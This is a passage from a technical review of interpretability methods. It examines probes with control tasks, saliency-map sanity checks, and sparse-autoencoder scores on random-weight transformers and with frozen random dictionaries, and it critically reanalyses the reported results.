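For parts of speech, the random layer saves 168 kilobits and the trained layer saves 270, so most of the saving requires no training. For semantic roles, the random layer saves only 16 kilobits out of 169. Part-of-speech tagging is unusually easy to solve from the identities of nearby words, so a good score on it is weak evidence about what a network has learned.

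Researchers still use description length, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). This measure reduces the need to tune the probe, but researchers still have to choose what kind of probe to train.

### Adding activations to a baseline

Conditional probing goes back to the question of which ELMo layer contains more grammar. The usual way to allow for word identity is to subtract the score of a probe on the word embedding *B* from that of a probe on the activation φ(*X*):

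$$\text{Perf}(\phi(X))-\text{Perf}(B).$$

As with the scores on the picture quiz, subtraction can hide a useful contribution. An activation that recorded only the tags of ambiguous words would get a negative score, because most words aren't ambiguous. Hewitt and colleagues give both probes the embedding instead:

$$\text{Perf}([B;\phi(X)])-\text{Perf}([B;\mathbf 0]).$$

The brackets indicate vectors joined end to end, and **0** is a vector of zeros in place of the activation. We now credit the layer only for what it adds.

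If performance is the negative log loss in bits, the difference estimates

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,\phi(X)),$$

where *Y* is the property and *H*<sub>𝒱</sub> is the uncertainty that remains for the best probe in a chosen family 𝒱, such as linear probes. The restriction to a family matters. An encrypted document contains exactly as much information about its topic as the original, in the ordinary sense of information theory, but only the original is any use to a reader without the key. Likewise, a network can't add information about grammar that wasn't in the sentence, but it can make that information easier to extract.

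On ELMo, subtracting the embedding's score gives 0.20 bits about parts of speech for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2. Conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20. This halves layer 1's lead, so Hewitt and Liang's suspicion about word identity was partly right. In RoBERTa, Hewitt and colleagues found that information about parts of speech seems to fade in later layers mainly because those layers lose what the embedding already provides. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning hardly changed the comparison between layers.

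A positive conditional score doesn't show that training produced the information. The embedding *B* identifies the current word but not its neighbours. Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM beat the lookup table by adding information about those neighbours, so conditional probing would presumably give that network a positive score too. One remedy would be to use the untrained network's activations as *B*.

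### Matching the control to the shortcut

A control task is only useful if it preserves the shortcut it is meant to detect. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to predict from two country names' activations whether the countries share a border. For the control, they shuffled all the labels, which left no rule to learn. On BERT, the probe scored 85.6% and the control 51%, so selectivity was roughly the margin over guessing. Shuffling also removes simpler shortcuts, such as memorising which countries are islands, so this control can't show whether the probe used one. The comparison with Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, is more informative, because a probe on those vectors scored 84.9%, almost as high as on BERT.

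In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) designed controls based on position in a text. They had language models solve problems step by step and saved the activation at every token. They then inserted each activation into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the activation by whether the model answered correctly. A linear probe predicted this label from the activation.

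Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by working out the position and predicting that position's success rate. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two control probes to test for this:

- For the first, all activations at a position get the same random label, so the probe can learn the labels only by recognising positions.
- For the second, the real labels are shuffled among the activations at each position. The success rate at every position stays the same, but the labels no longer depend on anything else about the activation.

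Each score below, averaged over 25 tasks, is the probability that the probe ranks a random successful activation above a random failed one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Real labels | Random label for each position | Real labels shuffled within positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The probes can partly recognise positions, but success rates by position explain little of the real probes' scores. Some individual results differ from the averages. For LLaMA on multistep arithmetic, the control with shuffled labels reaches 0.70, compared with 0.88 for the real probe. On Qwen's weakest task, questions about causes, the real probe scores only 0.52. Neither control rules out every shortcut, because shuffling also breaks the link between an activation and its question. A probe that only recognised easy questions would therefore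 score higher than both controls.

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested probes for nesting depth on small networks trained on sequences of nested brackets. As a control, Jiang gave each sequence the complete series of depth labels from another sequence. This preserves how depth usually changes along a sequence but breaks the link to the brackets. The control probes scored about 24%, the same as guessing from position alone, while the real probes scored 100%.

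A harder target was the type of the most recent bracket that is still open. Jiang tested it only after closing brackets that left a bracket from at least eight tokens earlier as the most recent open one. Neither the current token nor the position helped, but counting the brackets so far gave the right answer 75.5% of the time. Jiang therefore built a test set in which the counts and the last four tokens were equally common with both answers, which reduced the accuracy of baselines using them to exactly 50%.

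On this set, probes on the third of four layers scored 96.1% in transformers trained to predict the bracket's type and 54.3% in transformers trained on the same sequences to predict only nesting depth. Both cases used the same kind of probes and inputs, so the difference must come from what the networks had learned.

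## What do interpretability methods find in a network with random weights?

Zhang and Bowman used untrained LSTMs as a negative control for probes, which learn from labelled data. Other researchers have applied the same control to methods that need no labels, such as saliency maps and SAEs.

### Saliency maps of a randomised network

A saliency map is meant to mark the parts of an input, usually the pixels of an image, that matter most for a network's answer. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much a slight change in each pixel would change the score of the predicted class. Nobody knows the correct map for a real network, so people often chose between methods by how convincing their maps looked.

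Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that doesn't need a correct map:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random values and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

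"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised single layers of networks and trained networks on shuffled labels. A saliency map that explains what a network learned should change in each of these cases.

Plain gradients and GradCAM, a method based on the last convolutional layer, passed. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. It also computes gradients, but sets the negative ones to zero at each unit on the way back to the pixels. Its maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained network.

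Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values had mixed results. In one example, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. But the signs in the map, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the class, stopped correlating with those in the original map almost immediately. The outline comes from the image itself. If four fifths of an image's pixels are zero, as for a white digit on a black background, the maps from any two random gradients will both be zero at those pixels.

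### How much should a map change?

A map can also stay the same because it is correct for both the trained and the random network. An image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contains only the digit, so correct maps for both networks might highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore built tasks where the two maps should differ. In one task, each image joins two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network must name only the object from a particular group of classes. With Guided Backpropagation, the random network's map highlighted both photographs, while the trained network's highlighted only the espresso.

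This evidence consists largely of example maps judged by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. Still, the examples refute the idea that Guided Backpropagation always ignores the weights. They also make the test less useful for choosing a method, because plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both pass on these tasks.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. One common measure of the similarity between two maps *A* and *B* contains the factor

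$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where σ<sub>AB</sub> is their covariance, σ<sub>A</sub>² and σ<sub>B</sub>² are their variances and *C* is a small constant. If a method just outputs fresh random noise each time, the covariance is about zero, so the similarity is close to zero too. That is the best possible result on this test, so random noise is a trivial baseline that wins the ranking.

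A partly randomised network can also keep much of its original behaviour. ResNet-34, an image classifier, has skip connections that carry a layer's input past the layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should hardly have changed.

Something similar happens without skip connections, because large activations from the layers below usually still dominate. Suppose a unit receives two groups with the same number of activations, but those in one group are ten times as large and push the unit's value up. Binder and colleagues prove a formula which implies that random weights give the group with smaller activations the greater influence only about 3% of the time.

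They recommend using the test only as a pass-or-fail check. Neither critique disputes that an explanation of a trained network should depend on its weights. The disagreement is about how much the explanation should change when the weights are randomized, which depends on what a random network preserves.

### How to score the explanation of a latent

Researchers compared saliency maps directly, but they usually compare SAEs by their scores. One of the most popular is the auto-interpretability score, which measures how well a language model's explanation of a latent predicts where the latent fires.

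In the original version, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, GPT-4 used the explanation to predict how strongly a neuron would fire on each token. This is expensive. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced cheaper tests. The system built on them costs about 150 times less, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). The test called fuzzing works like this:

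1. Collect passages of text in which the latent fires strongly.
2. Show them to a language model and ask for a short explanation of what the latent responds to.
3. Mark some tokens in a set of passages. In some passages the marks are on tokens where the latent fires, and in others they are on tokens where it doesn't.
4. Give a language model the explanation and ask which passages have the right tokens marked.

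Detection is a related test without the marks, in which the task is to identify the passages that contain a token that activates the latent. Researchers often report results from either test on the ranking scale that Mehrafarin and Konstas used for their probes, where guessing gives 0.5.

If a latent fires only on the word "papers", its explanation is easy to write and apply, so the score should be close to 1. But even an untrained network can give "papers" a different activation from other words.

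### Pythia with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the score falls when the network has learned nothing. They used five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they compared the trained model, three versions with random weights and a noise control:

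| Version | Vectors for the input tokens | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance |
| Re-randomised completely | Random, with the trained embeddings' mean and variance | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance |
| Step 0 | As initialised, before any training | As initialised, before any training |
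| Noise control | New random vector at every occurrence of a token | Trained |

They trained separate SAEs for each version, at layers throughout the network, on 100 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as there were numbers in the activation, and used 32 latents at a time. Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, then explained and scored 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE.

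On the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control was close to chance. At the other sizes, the random networks were also generally much closer to the trained network than to the noise control. The same was broadly true of how accurately the SAEs reconstructed the activations.

In the noise control, a network with trained weights scores near chance when given meaningless input, so the test isn't so lenient that everything passes. A network with random weights still scores well on real text. The score therefore seems to depend more on whether each token has a consistent vector than on whether the network has learned anything.

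Size and depth both mattered:

- **Size:** Scores rose with model size for every version except the noise control. On the smallest model, the random networks scored relatively low, but the gap had narrowed by 6.9 billion parameters.
- **Depth:** On the three smallest models, scores tended to fall in later layers, both for the trained network and for the random ones. On the model with 1 billion parameters, there was no general decline.

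Heap and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs have more specific latents, which are easier to explain. This is plausible because only the larger SAEs could give every token its own latent. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, while the SAEs have 32,768 latents on the smallest model and 262,144 on the largest.

But other results in the paper count against this explanation. On the model with 160 million parameters, the scores stayed stable whether the dictionary had 16 latents per number in the activation, 128, or something in between. On the model with 1 billion parameters, SAEs with only 2 latents per number and 4 latents active at a time reconstructed the activations much worse, yet their auto-interpretability scores were similar. So it is unclear why random networks do better as they get larger.

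Heap and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a billion training tokens and found similar patterns, which makes it less likely that the main result is an accident of the SAE training. But they used only one family of language models and only one model to write and score the explanations.

### Measures that do and don't separate the networks

One standard SAE metric looks as though it should separate trained from random networks easily. It measures how well the network still predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. If *H* is the network's prediction loss, the score is

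$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{H_{\text{zeros}}-H_{\text{SAE}}}{H_{\text{zeros}}-H_{\text{original}}},$$

where "zeros" means replacing the activation with zeros. For a trained network, the three losses might be 10 with zeros, 3.5 with the SAE and 3 with the original activation, which gives 6.5/7, or 0.93.

A random network's predictions are useless whatever one puts in that layer. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8, so the three losses might be 10.82 with zeros, 10.83 with the SAE and 10.84 with the original. The score would then be 0.5, but if the SAE loss were 10.81, it would be −0.5. The numerator and denominator are both tiny, so the ratio has no useful meaning, and Heap and colleagues say that it only makes sense for the trained network.

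A measure that did separate them was how widely a latent's firing spreads over different tokens. Take the passages where a latent fires most strongly, and let *p*<sub>t</sub> be the share of its total activation that falls on token *t*. The entropy is

$$-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t .$$

A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

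In the trained networks, this entropy rose in later layers, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random networks, it tended to be lower and did not show this rise. A latent in layer 20 of a random network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", in a lighting company's name and in "Tony Stark". Another, in layer 28, responded to the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov". By contrast, a latent in layer 8 of the trained network responded to "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

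The noise control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of quality. The trained and random networks differ most clearly when entropy and the fuzzing score are considered together. Latents that fired on many different tokens usually had poor explanations in the random networks, but some in the trained network had good ones.

The measure can also miss learned features. A latent that fires on "bank" only in passages about rivers would have an entropy of zero, although the network must use context to distinguish this meaning from the financial one. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy does not directly measure abstractness. They offer it to show that average auto-interpretability scores leave out something important.

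### Where could the sparse structure come from?

An SAE works well only if a few directions are enough to approximate each activation. Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons this might be true of a random network. Text may already have this sparse structure, which random weights preserve, or the random network may create it.

The argument for preservation is simple for a single layer without nonlinearities. Suppose an input is a sum of feature directions **d**<sub>i</sub>, few of them active at once, plus some noise **ε**. Multiplying it by any weight matrix *W* gives

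$$W\mathbf x=W\Big(\sum_i z_i\mathbf d_i+\boldsymbol\varepsilon\Big)=\sum_i z_i\,(W\mathbf d_i)+W\boldsymbol\varepsilon .$$

The directions have changed but the coefficients *z*<sub>i</sub> have not, so if only five features were active in the input, the same five are active in the output.

Heap and colleagues tested the effect of nonlinearities using artificial inputs generated from 512 features packed into 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. They passed these inputs through a small, random two-layer network and trained SAEs on the inputs and on the outputs. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with Gaussian noise of the same mean and standard deviation.

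On the inputs, the SAEs needed far fewer active latents to reach the same accuracy for the artificial features than for the noise. The difference was small on the outputs because the random network had made even plain noise fairly easy to describe with a few latents. This supports the idea that random networks create sparse structure. Real word vectors also became easier to describe after passing through a random network.

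These experiments measure sparsity, but sparse latents need not make sense to a person. The noise control in the main experiment scored no better than chance, which suggests that good explanation scores depend on structure in the input rather than on the network alone. This evidence is indirect, because the control used trained weights.

In a random network, these methods are probably finding the identity of each token. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the activation it received, so the network carries the current token's vector forward, much as in a ResNet. This would also fit Zhang and Bowman's finding that nearby words were easier to identify from untrained LSTMs than from trained ones. Heap and colleagues leave open which of their two explanations matters more in a full transformer.

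### Is the SAE simply right about the random network?

Finding interpretable latents in a random network isn't necessarily a mistake. The network's activations do contain information about which token it has received, so an SAE that finds a latent for "Stark" has described the network correctly. Heap and colleagues themselves suggest that SAEs might be faithfully interpreting the simple computation that a random network performs. Adebayo and colleagues made a similar point about saliency maps, which can carry information about a network's architecture even when they don't depend on its weights.

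The objection seems correct but limited. The results from random networks don't show that the latents are false, but they do show that a good score doesn't require learned features. This matters because people often use the score to argue that an SAE has found something the network learned. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade claims about features on a scale from a feature's presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. They point out that a network may not use a feature even if someone can describe it well in words.

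Average scores can also be unreliable for comparing SAEs on the same trained network, because a design could raise its average by giving more latents to single tokens, even if it found fewer of the abstract features that researchers want.

Nor do the results show that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks. The examples and the entropy measurements suggest that they do, and Heap and colleagues say so explicitly. (Korznikov and colleagues' frozen dictionaries are a different control, in which the network is trained and part of the SAE is random.)

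### Tests that random networks fail

According to Heap and colleagues, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found that auto-interpretability scores clearly distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. This fits the larger gap on the smallest Pythia model, but a one-layer transformer differs too much from a model with 6.9 billion parameters for the comparison to explain much about why size matters.

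Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used small transformers trained on the written moves of chess and Othello games. The text gives only the moves, but one can work out the position after each move and check whether any latents represent it. They used two scores:

- **Coverage** takes each property from a fixed list, such as "there is a knight on f3", and finds the single latent whose firing best matches it. The score is the average F1 of these matches.
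- **Board reconstruction** uses only latents that are right at least 95% of the time about some property, and measures how well they recover the whole position together.

| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

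Reconstruction separates the networks much better than coverage does, probably because chance matches raise coverage. If a property holds in a quarter of positions and an unrelated latent fires in a quarter of positions, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.25, which is close to the random network's score on Othello. Chance matches rarely reach 95% precision, so they contribute little to reconstruction.

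Heap and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to the data. They argue that language consists of concepts that each appear rarely, whereas a useful concept in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

The scoring method probably matters as well. Auto-interpretability allows any explanation that fits the latent, so a latent that responds to a single token can score very well. Karvonen and colleagues fixed the list of properties in advance, and a network must combine many moves to compute which piece is on a square. A random network can preserve the moves without computing the position. But scoring can't be the whole explanation, because the experiment with the one-layer transformer also used auto-interpretability.

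Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, looked for concepts using only the sign of each number in an activation, without an SAE. For each of 175 concepts, such as animals or emotions, they took 50 tokens and looked for the number whose sign best distinguished those tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. Its average score was between 0.85 and 0.88 on four trained language models, where 0.5 would mean no information. For random sets of 50 tokens, 95% of scores were below about 0.65.

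In a completely random network, the score on this test should fall to the level of those random sets. Tokens enter the network separately, and if their vectors are random, the tokens for animals have no more in common than any other 50 tokens.

That argument fails if the network keeps its trained token vectors. Nalagatla and colleagues found nearly all the concepts in the table of token vectors, without running the network. A network with trained vectors and otherwise random weights might therefore still pass, so it matters which weights the control randomises.

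The board-game and sign tests both use properties that can't be determined from the identity of a single token. A network needs information from training to group "cat" with "horse", or to represent that a knight is still on f3, whereas recognising "Stark" requires only that the same token always has the same vector.

### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

Some interpretability methods change a network's activations and check whether its output changes as predicted. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that these methods can also fail the random-network test, even though a random network can't perform the task.

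They studied causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Their main language task uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". A simple algorithm first determines whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and then picks the name accordingly. To test whether a network does the same, one looks for a part of its activation that stores the order:

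1. Run the network on two sentences and save the activations **h** and **h**′ at one layer.
2. Apply an invertible function φ to both, which is meant to put the stored order into a fixed block of numbers.
3. Replace that block in φ(**h**) with the one from φ(**h**′).
4. Undo φ, let the network continue, and check whether it outputs the name that the algorithm would give after the same swap.

The share of correct outputs is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers train φ to maximize this accuracy, and usually restrict φ to linear functions. The definition of causal abstraction does not require that restriction, so Sutter and colleagues also tried nonlinear functions, using small invertible neural networks.

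A nonlinear φ reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights. Another task takes two pairs of vectors and tests whether both pairs match or both differ. Accuracy on that task was above 80% for a small random network. In these cases, φ must be performing most of the computation. A random network usually preserves enough information to identify the input, and for almost any output, some activation will make the network produce it. A flexible φ can learn to connect each input to an activation that produces the required output.

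Sutter and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a suitable φ exists for any algorithm and any network. One assumption is that the network solves the task, so the theorem doesn't cover the random networks, for which the evidence is experimental.

Hewitt and Liang found the same difficulty with probes, where a large classifier could learn random tags by itself. Testing on new material helps here too. The nonlinear φ had low accuracy when the training and test sentences used different names, so it had apparently learned to handle particular names rather than to find their order in general.

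Restricting φ to linear functions also helped. On the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a linear φ came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. The less flexible nonlinear functions also did better as training went on. But even the linear φ sometimes scored higher than the network on the task itself, which suggests the linear φ too had learned part of the task.

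## Do trained feature dictionaries beat random ones?

Heap and colleagues randomised the network and trained SAEs on it as usual. The opposite control keeps the trained network and randomises part of the SAE. If the resulting dictionary still scores well, a high score doesn't require learned directions.

In Korznikov and colleagues' summary figures, random dictionaries score about as well as fully trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The detailed results are much less even.

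### Three ways to freeze a dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues restricted either the encoder, which decides when each latent fires, or the decoder, which holds the latents' directions:

- In the frozen decoder, all directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder, each latent responds to a fixed random projection of the activation. Its firing threshold and its decoder direction still learn.
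- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles.)

They drew the random values in two ways. The "iso" version makes all directions equally likely. The "cov" version favours the directions in which the network's real activations vary most, so it already contains some information about the network.

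Each of these baselines is an SAE that is at least partly trained. On Gemma-2-2B, the encoder and the decoder each have about 170 million weights, and at least one always trains freely. Shi and colleagues make the same point and conclude that the baselines limit what a score shows about learned directions, not about learning in general.

The main experiments use layer 12 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B. Korznikov and colleagues repeated them on layer 19 of the same model and on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, where the SAEs had 131,072 latents. Training each SAE on 500 million tokens of web text took about 12 hours on one GPU. The trained SAEs and the baselines had the same starting values, data order and settings. Most results are for two modern designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest responses in each batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a firing threshold for each latent. The detailed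 comparisons use SAEs with an average of 160 active latents per token.

### How sparse probing and causal editing are scored

Sparse probing tests whether individual latents correspond to concepts that people care about. The concepts come from five areas: professions, product reviews, natural languages, programming languages and news topics. For each concept, the test works like this:

1. Run the network and the SAE on texts with and without the concept.
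2. Compute each latent's average activation on the two groups, and select the latent with the largest difference (top-1) or the five largest (top-5).
3. Train a linear probe to recognise the concept from the selected latents alone, and report its accuracy. Guessing gives 0.5.

This score depends only on when and how strongly the latents fire, which the encoder determines, and not on the decoder directions. The same is true of the auto-interpretability score. The frozen encoder is therefore the more direct control for both scores, because an SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn when each latent should fire.

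Causal editing uses RAVEL, a test of whether one can change a single fact in a network without disturbing related facts:

1. Give the network a statement about Paris, and encode the activation at the word "Paris" with the SAE.
2. Do the same for another city, such as Tokyo.
3. Train a mask that selects some latents, and replace their values for Paris with those for Tokyo.
4. Decode the result, put it back into the network and let the network continue.

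If the aim is to change the country, the network should now place Paris in Japan but still output that people there speak French. The "cause" score is how often the intended fact changes, the "isolation" score is how often the other facts stay the same, and the RAVEL score is the average of the two:

$$\text{RAVEL}=\frac{\text{cause}+\text{isolation}}{2}.$$

On RAVEL, an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, the average of a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of about 1. An edit that replaces every fact about Paris with the matching fact about Tokyo also scores about 0.5, because its cause score is about 1 and its isolation score is about 0. A RAVEL score of 0.5 is therefore a trivial baseline, like the empty agent's 38% on τ-bench.

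One baseline confirms this by accident. On Llama, a JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder failed to learn anything. It explained none of the variance in the activations, and its latents predicted concepts no better than guessing. It still scored 0.485 on RAVEL, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

### The results at layer 12

The table gives results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with standard deviations across runs for probing and editing. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the SAE reproduces.

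| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, top-1 | Probing, top-5 | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.849 ± 0.025 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| Frozen decoder (iso) | 0.430 | 0.669 ± 0.010 | 0.768 ± 0.013 | 0.562 ± 0.027 |
| Frozen decoder (cov) | 0.570 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.797 ± 0.014 | 0.554 ± 0.028 |
| Soft-frozen decoder (iso) | 0.785 | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.723 ± 0.031 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
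| Frozen encoder (iso) | 0.475 | 0.638 ± 0.013 | 0.731 ± 0.013 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |
| Frozen encoder (cov) | 0.112 | 0.609 ± 0.010 | 0.682 ± 0.008 | 0.400 ± 0.039 |

The latest version of the paper adds significance tests that compare each baseline with the matching trained SAE. Five baselines, two SAE designs and three layers give 30 comparisons for each score. The differences were significant in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing.

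The averages also favour the trained SAEs more consistently than the headline result suggests. The trained SAE did better in all 30 comparisons on top-1 probing and in 28 of 30 on editing, where the two exceptions were the soft-frozen decoders at layer 12. These comparisons are not independent, because each trained SAE appears in five of them. The two SAEs may still differ where a test found no significant difference. The trained SAE's editing score has a standard deviation of 0.049, so a test could easily miss a moderate gap.

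In the tests on Llama, six of the eight strictly frozen SAEs did significantly worse than the trained SAE on top-1 probing, and all eight did significantly worse on editing. The two soft-frozen decoders came closest to the trained SAE, and neither did significantly worse on either score.

But on Llama and on layer 19 of Gemma, even the trained SAEs barely edit anything. An edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. On layer 19, the trained SAEs score 0.51 and all the baselines score between 0.49 and 0.51. A near tie there is not evidence that random directions edit as well as learned ones, so Shi and colleagues treat layer 12 as the informative comparison for editing.

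### Three headline figures from different baselines

No single baseline produced all three headline figures. The 0.69 on probing comes from the frozen decoder with cov values, which scored only 0.55 on editing. The 0.73 on editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored 0.66 on probing. The 0.87 on interpretability also appears to come from the soft-frozen decoder, though Korznikov and colleagues give its average as 0.88 elsewhere in the paper. Picking the best of five baselines for each score also favours the baselines, because chance affects every average.

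The comparison changes again after subtracting the score a trivial method gets, which is 0.5 on probing and about 0.5 on editing. The next table shows how much of the trained SAE's remaining score each baseline reaches.

| Baseline | Probing, top-1 | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder (iso) | 76% | 28% |
| Frozen decoder (cov) | 87% | 25% |
| Soft-frozen decoder (iso) | 72% | 104% |
| Frozen encoder (iso) | 62% | 64% |

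With strictly random directions, the SAE lost about three quarters of its editing ability. The frozen decoder did slightly better at other sparsity levels, but its editing score never got much above 0.62. The main comparison, 0.73 with 0.72, therefore depends on the one baseline whose directions can change.

Interpretability scores show a similar pattern. The frozen encoder is the direct control here, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Among the best latents from the frozen encoder and the soft-frozen decoder, Korznikov and colleagues found some that respond to kindness, to future deadlines and to the names of sports teams. These are more abstract than the single tokens that Heap and colleagues found in random networks, presumably because Korznikov and colleagues used a trained network. But they are the best of 200 latents, so they don't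 show what a random projection usually finds.

The probing result is the strongest evidence against trained dictionaries. In the JumpReLU design, the SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.702 on top-1 probing, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.704. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to dictionary size, arguing that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match any given concept by chance. The SAE with a frozen encoder supports this explanation, because its latents respond to random projections and the best one still scored 0.638. Learning also contributes to the frozen-decoder score, since that SAE's encoder is trained on real activations.

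Top-1 accuracy on layer 12 is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has learned good directions. The gap between trained SAEs and their baselines is clearer when probing uses more latents or a different layer. With top-5 probing on layer 12, BatchTopK scores 0.849 and its best baseline scores 0.797. With top-1 probing on layer 19, the trained SAE scores 0.806 and neither frozen decoder scores above 0.730.

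The baselines do less well on reconstruction, but the soft-frozen decoders still explain about as much variance as fully trained ReLU SAEs, the older standard design. So on this measure, the gain from replacing the older design with the newer ones is about as large as the gain from training the decoder freely instead of keeping it nearly fixed.

### How far a soft-frozen decoder can move

The adjustments permitted by a cosine of 0.8 are not vanishingly small in a space with thousands of dimensions, although Korznikov and colleagues describe them that way.

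Let **r** be a latent's random starting direction and **f** a feature's direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. Now move the latent to

$$\mathbf d=0.8\,\mathbf r+0.6\,\mathbf f .$$

The new direction also has length 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine with the starting direction is 0.8, so it satisfies the constraint, and its cosine with the feature has risen from 0 to 0.6. In general, a decoder that must keep a cosine of τ with its starting direction can reach a cosine of √(1 − τ²) with any feature at right angles to that direction.

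| Required cosine with the start | Permitted rotation | Possible cosine with an orthogonal feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 |
| 1.00 | 0° | 0 |

For comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.02. Even the best of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with a given feature. A soft-frozen latent can therefore align with a feature far better than random directions would, and each latent in the dictionary can do this for a different feature.

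Several latents can do better together. Suppose *k* latents each move towards the same feature in this way, from starting directions that are at right angles to one another. The random parts partly cancel when the latents fire together, and the cosine between their sum and the feature is

$$\frac{0.6\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{0.36\,k+0.64}},$$

which is 0.83 for four latents and 0.92 for ten. With 160 latents active at a time, an SAE has room for such groups. This is only what the constraint permits, and training may use the freedom differently.

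Korznikov and colleagues offer a probability bound as evidence that the soft-frozen decoder can't find real features. A feature is within reach, in their sense, if its direction has a cosine of at least τ with the starting direction of one of the *m* latents. In *n* dimensions, the probability of this for an arbitrary feature is at most

$$m\,e^{-n\tau^2/2}=73{,}728\times e^{-737}\approx 5\times10^{-316}.$$

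The calculation is right, but it only rules out a latent that points exactly along the feature. A cosine of 0.6 is still possible for any feature, so the bound doesn't establish their conclusion that the decoder is unlikely to align with arbitrary features beyond chance.

The results also suggest that the permitted movement matters. The frozen decoder with iso values starts from the same directions as the soft-frozen one but must keep a cosine of 1 with them. Relaxing that requirement to 0.8 raises explained variance from 0.430 to 0.785, which closes 84% of the gap to the fully trained SAE, and raises the editing score from 0.562 to 0.728. In the JumpReLU design, the same change raises the editing score from 0.591 to 0.739. If the soft-frozen decoder worked mainly by combining random directions, the strictly frozen one should have scored much closer to it.

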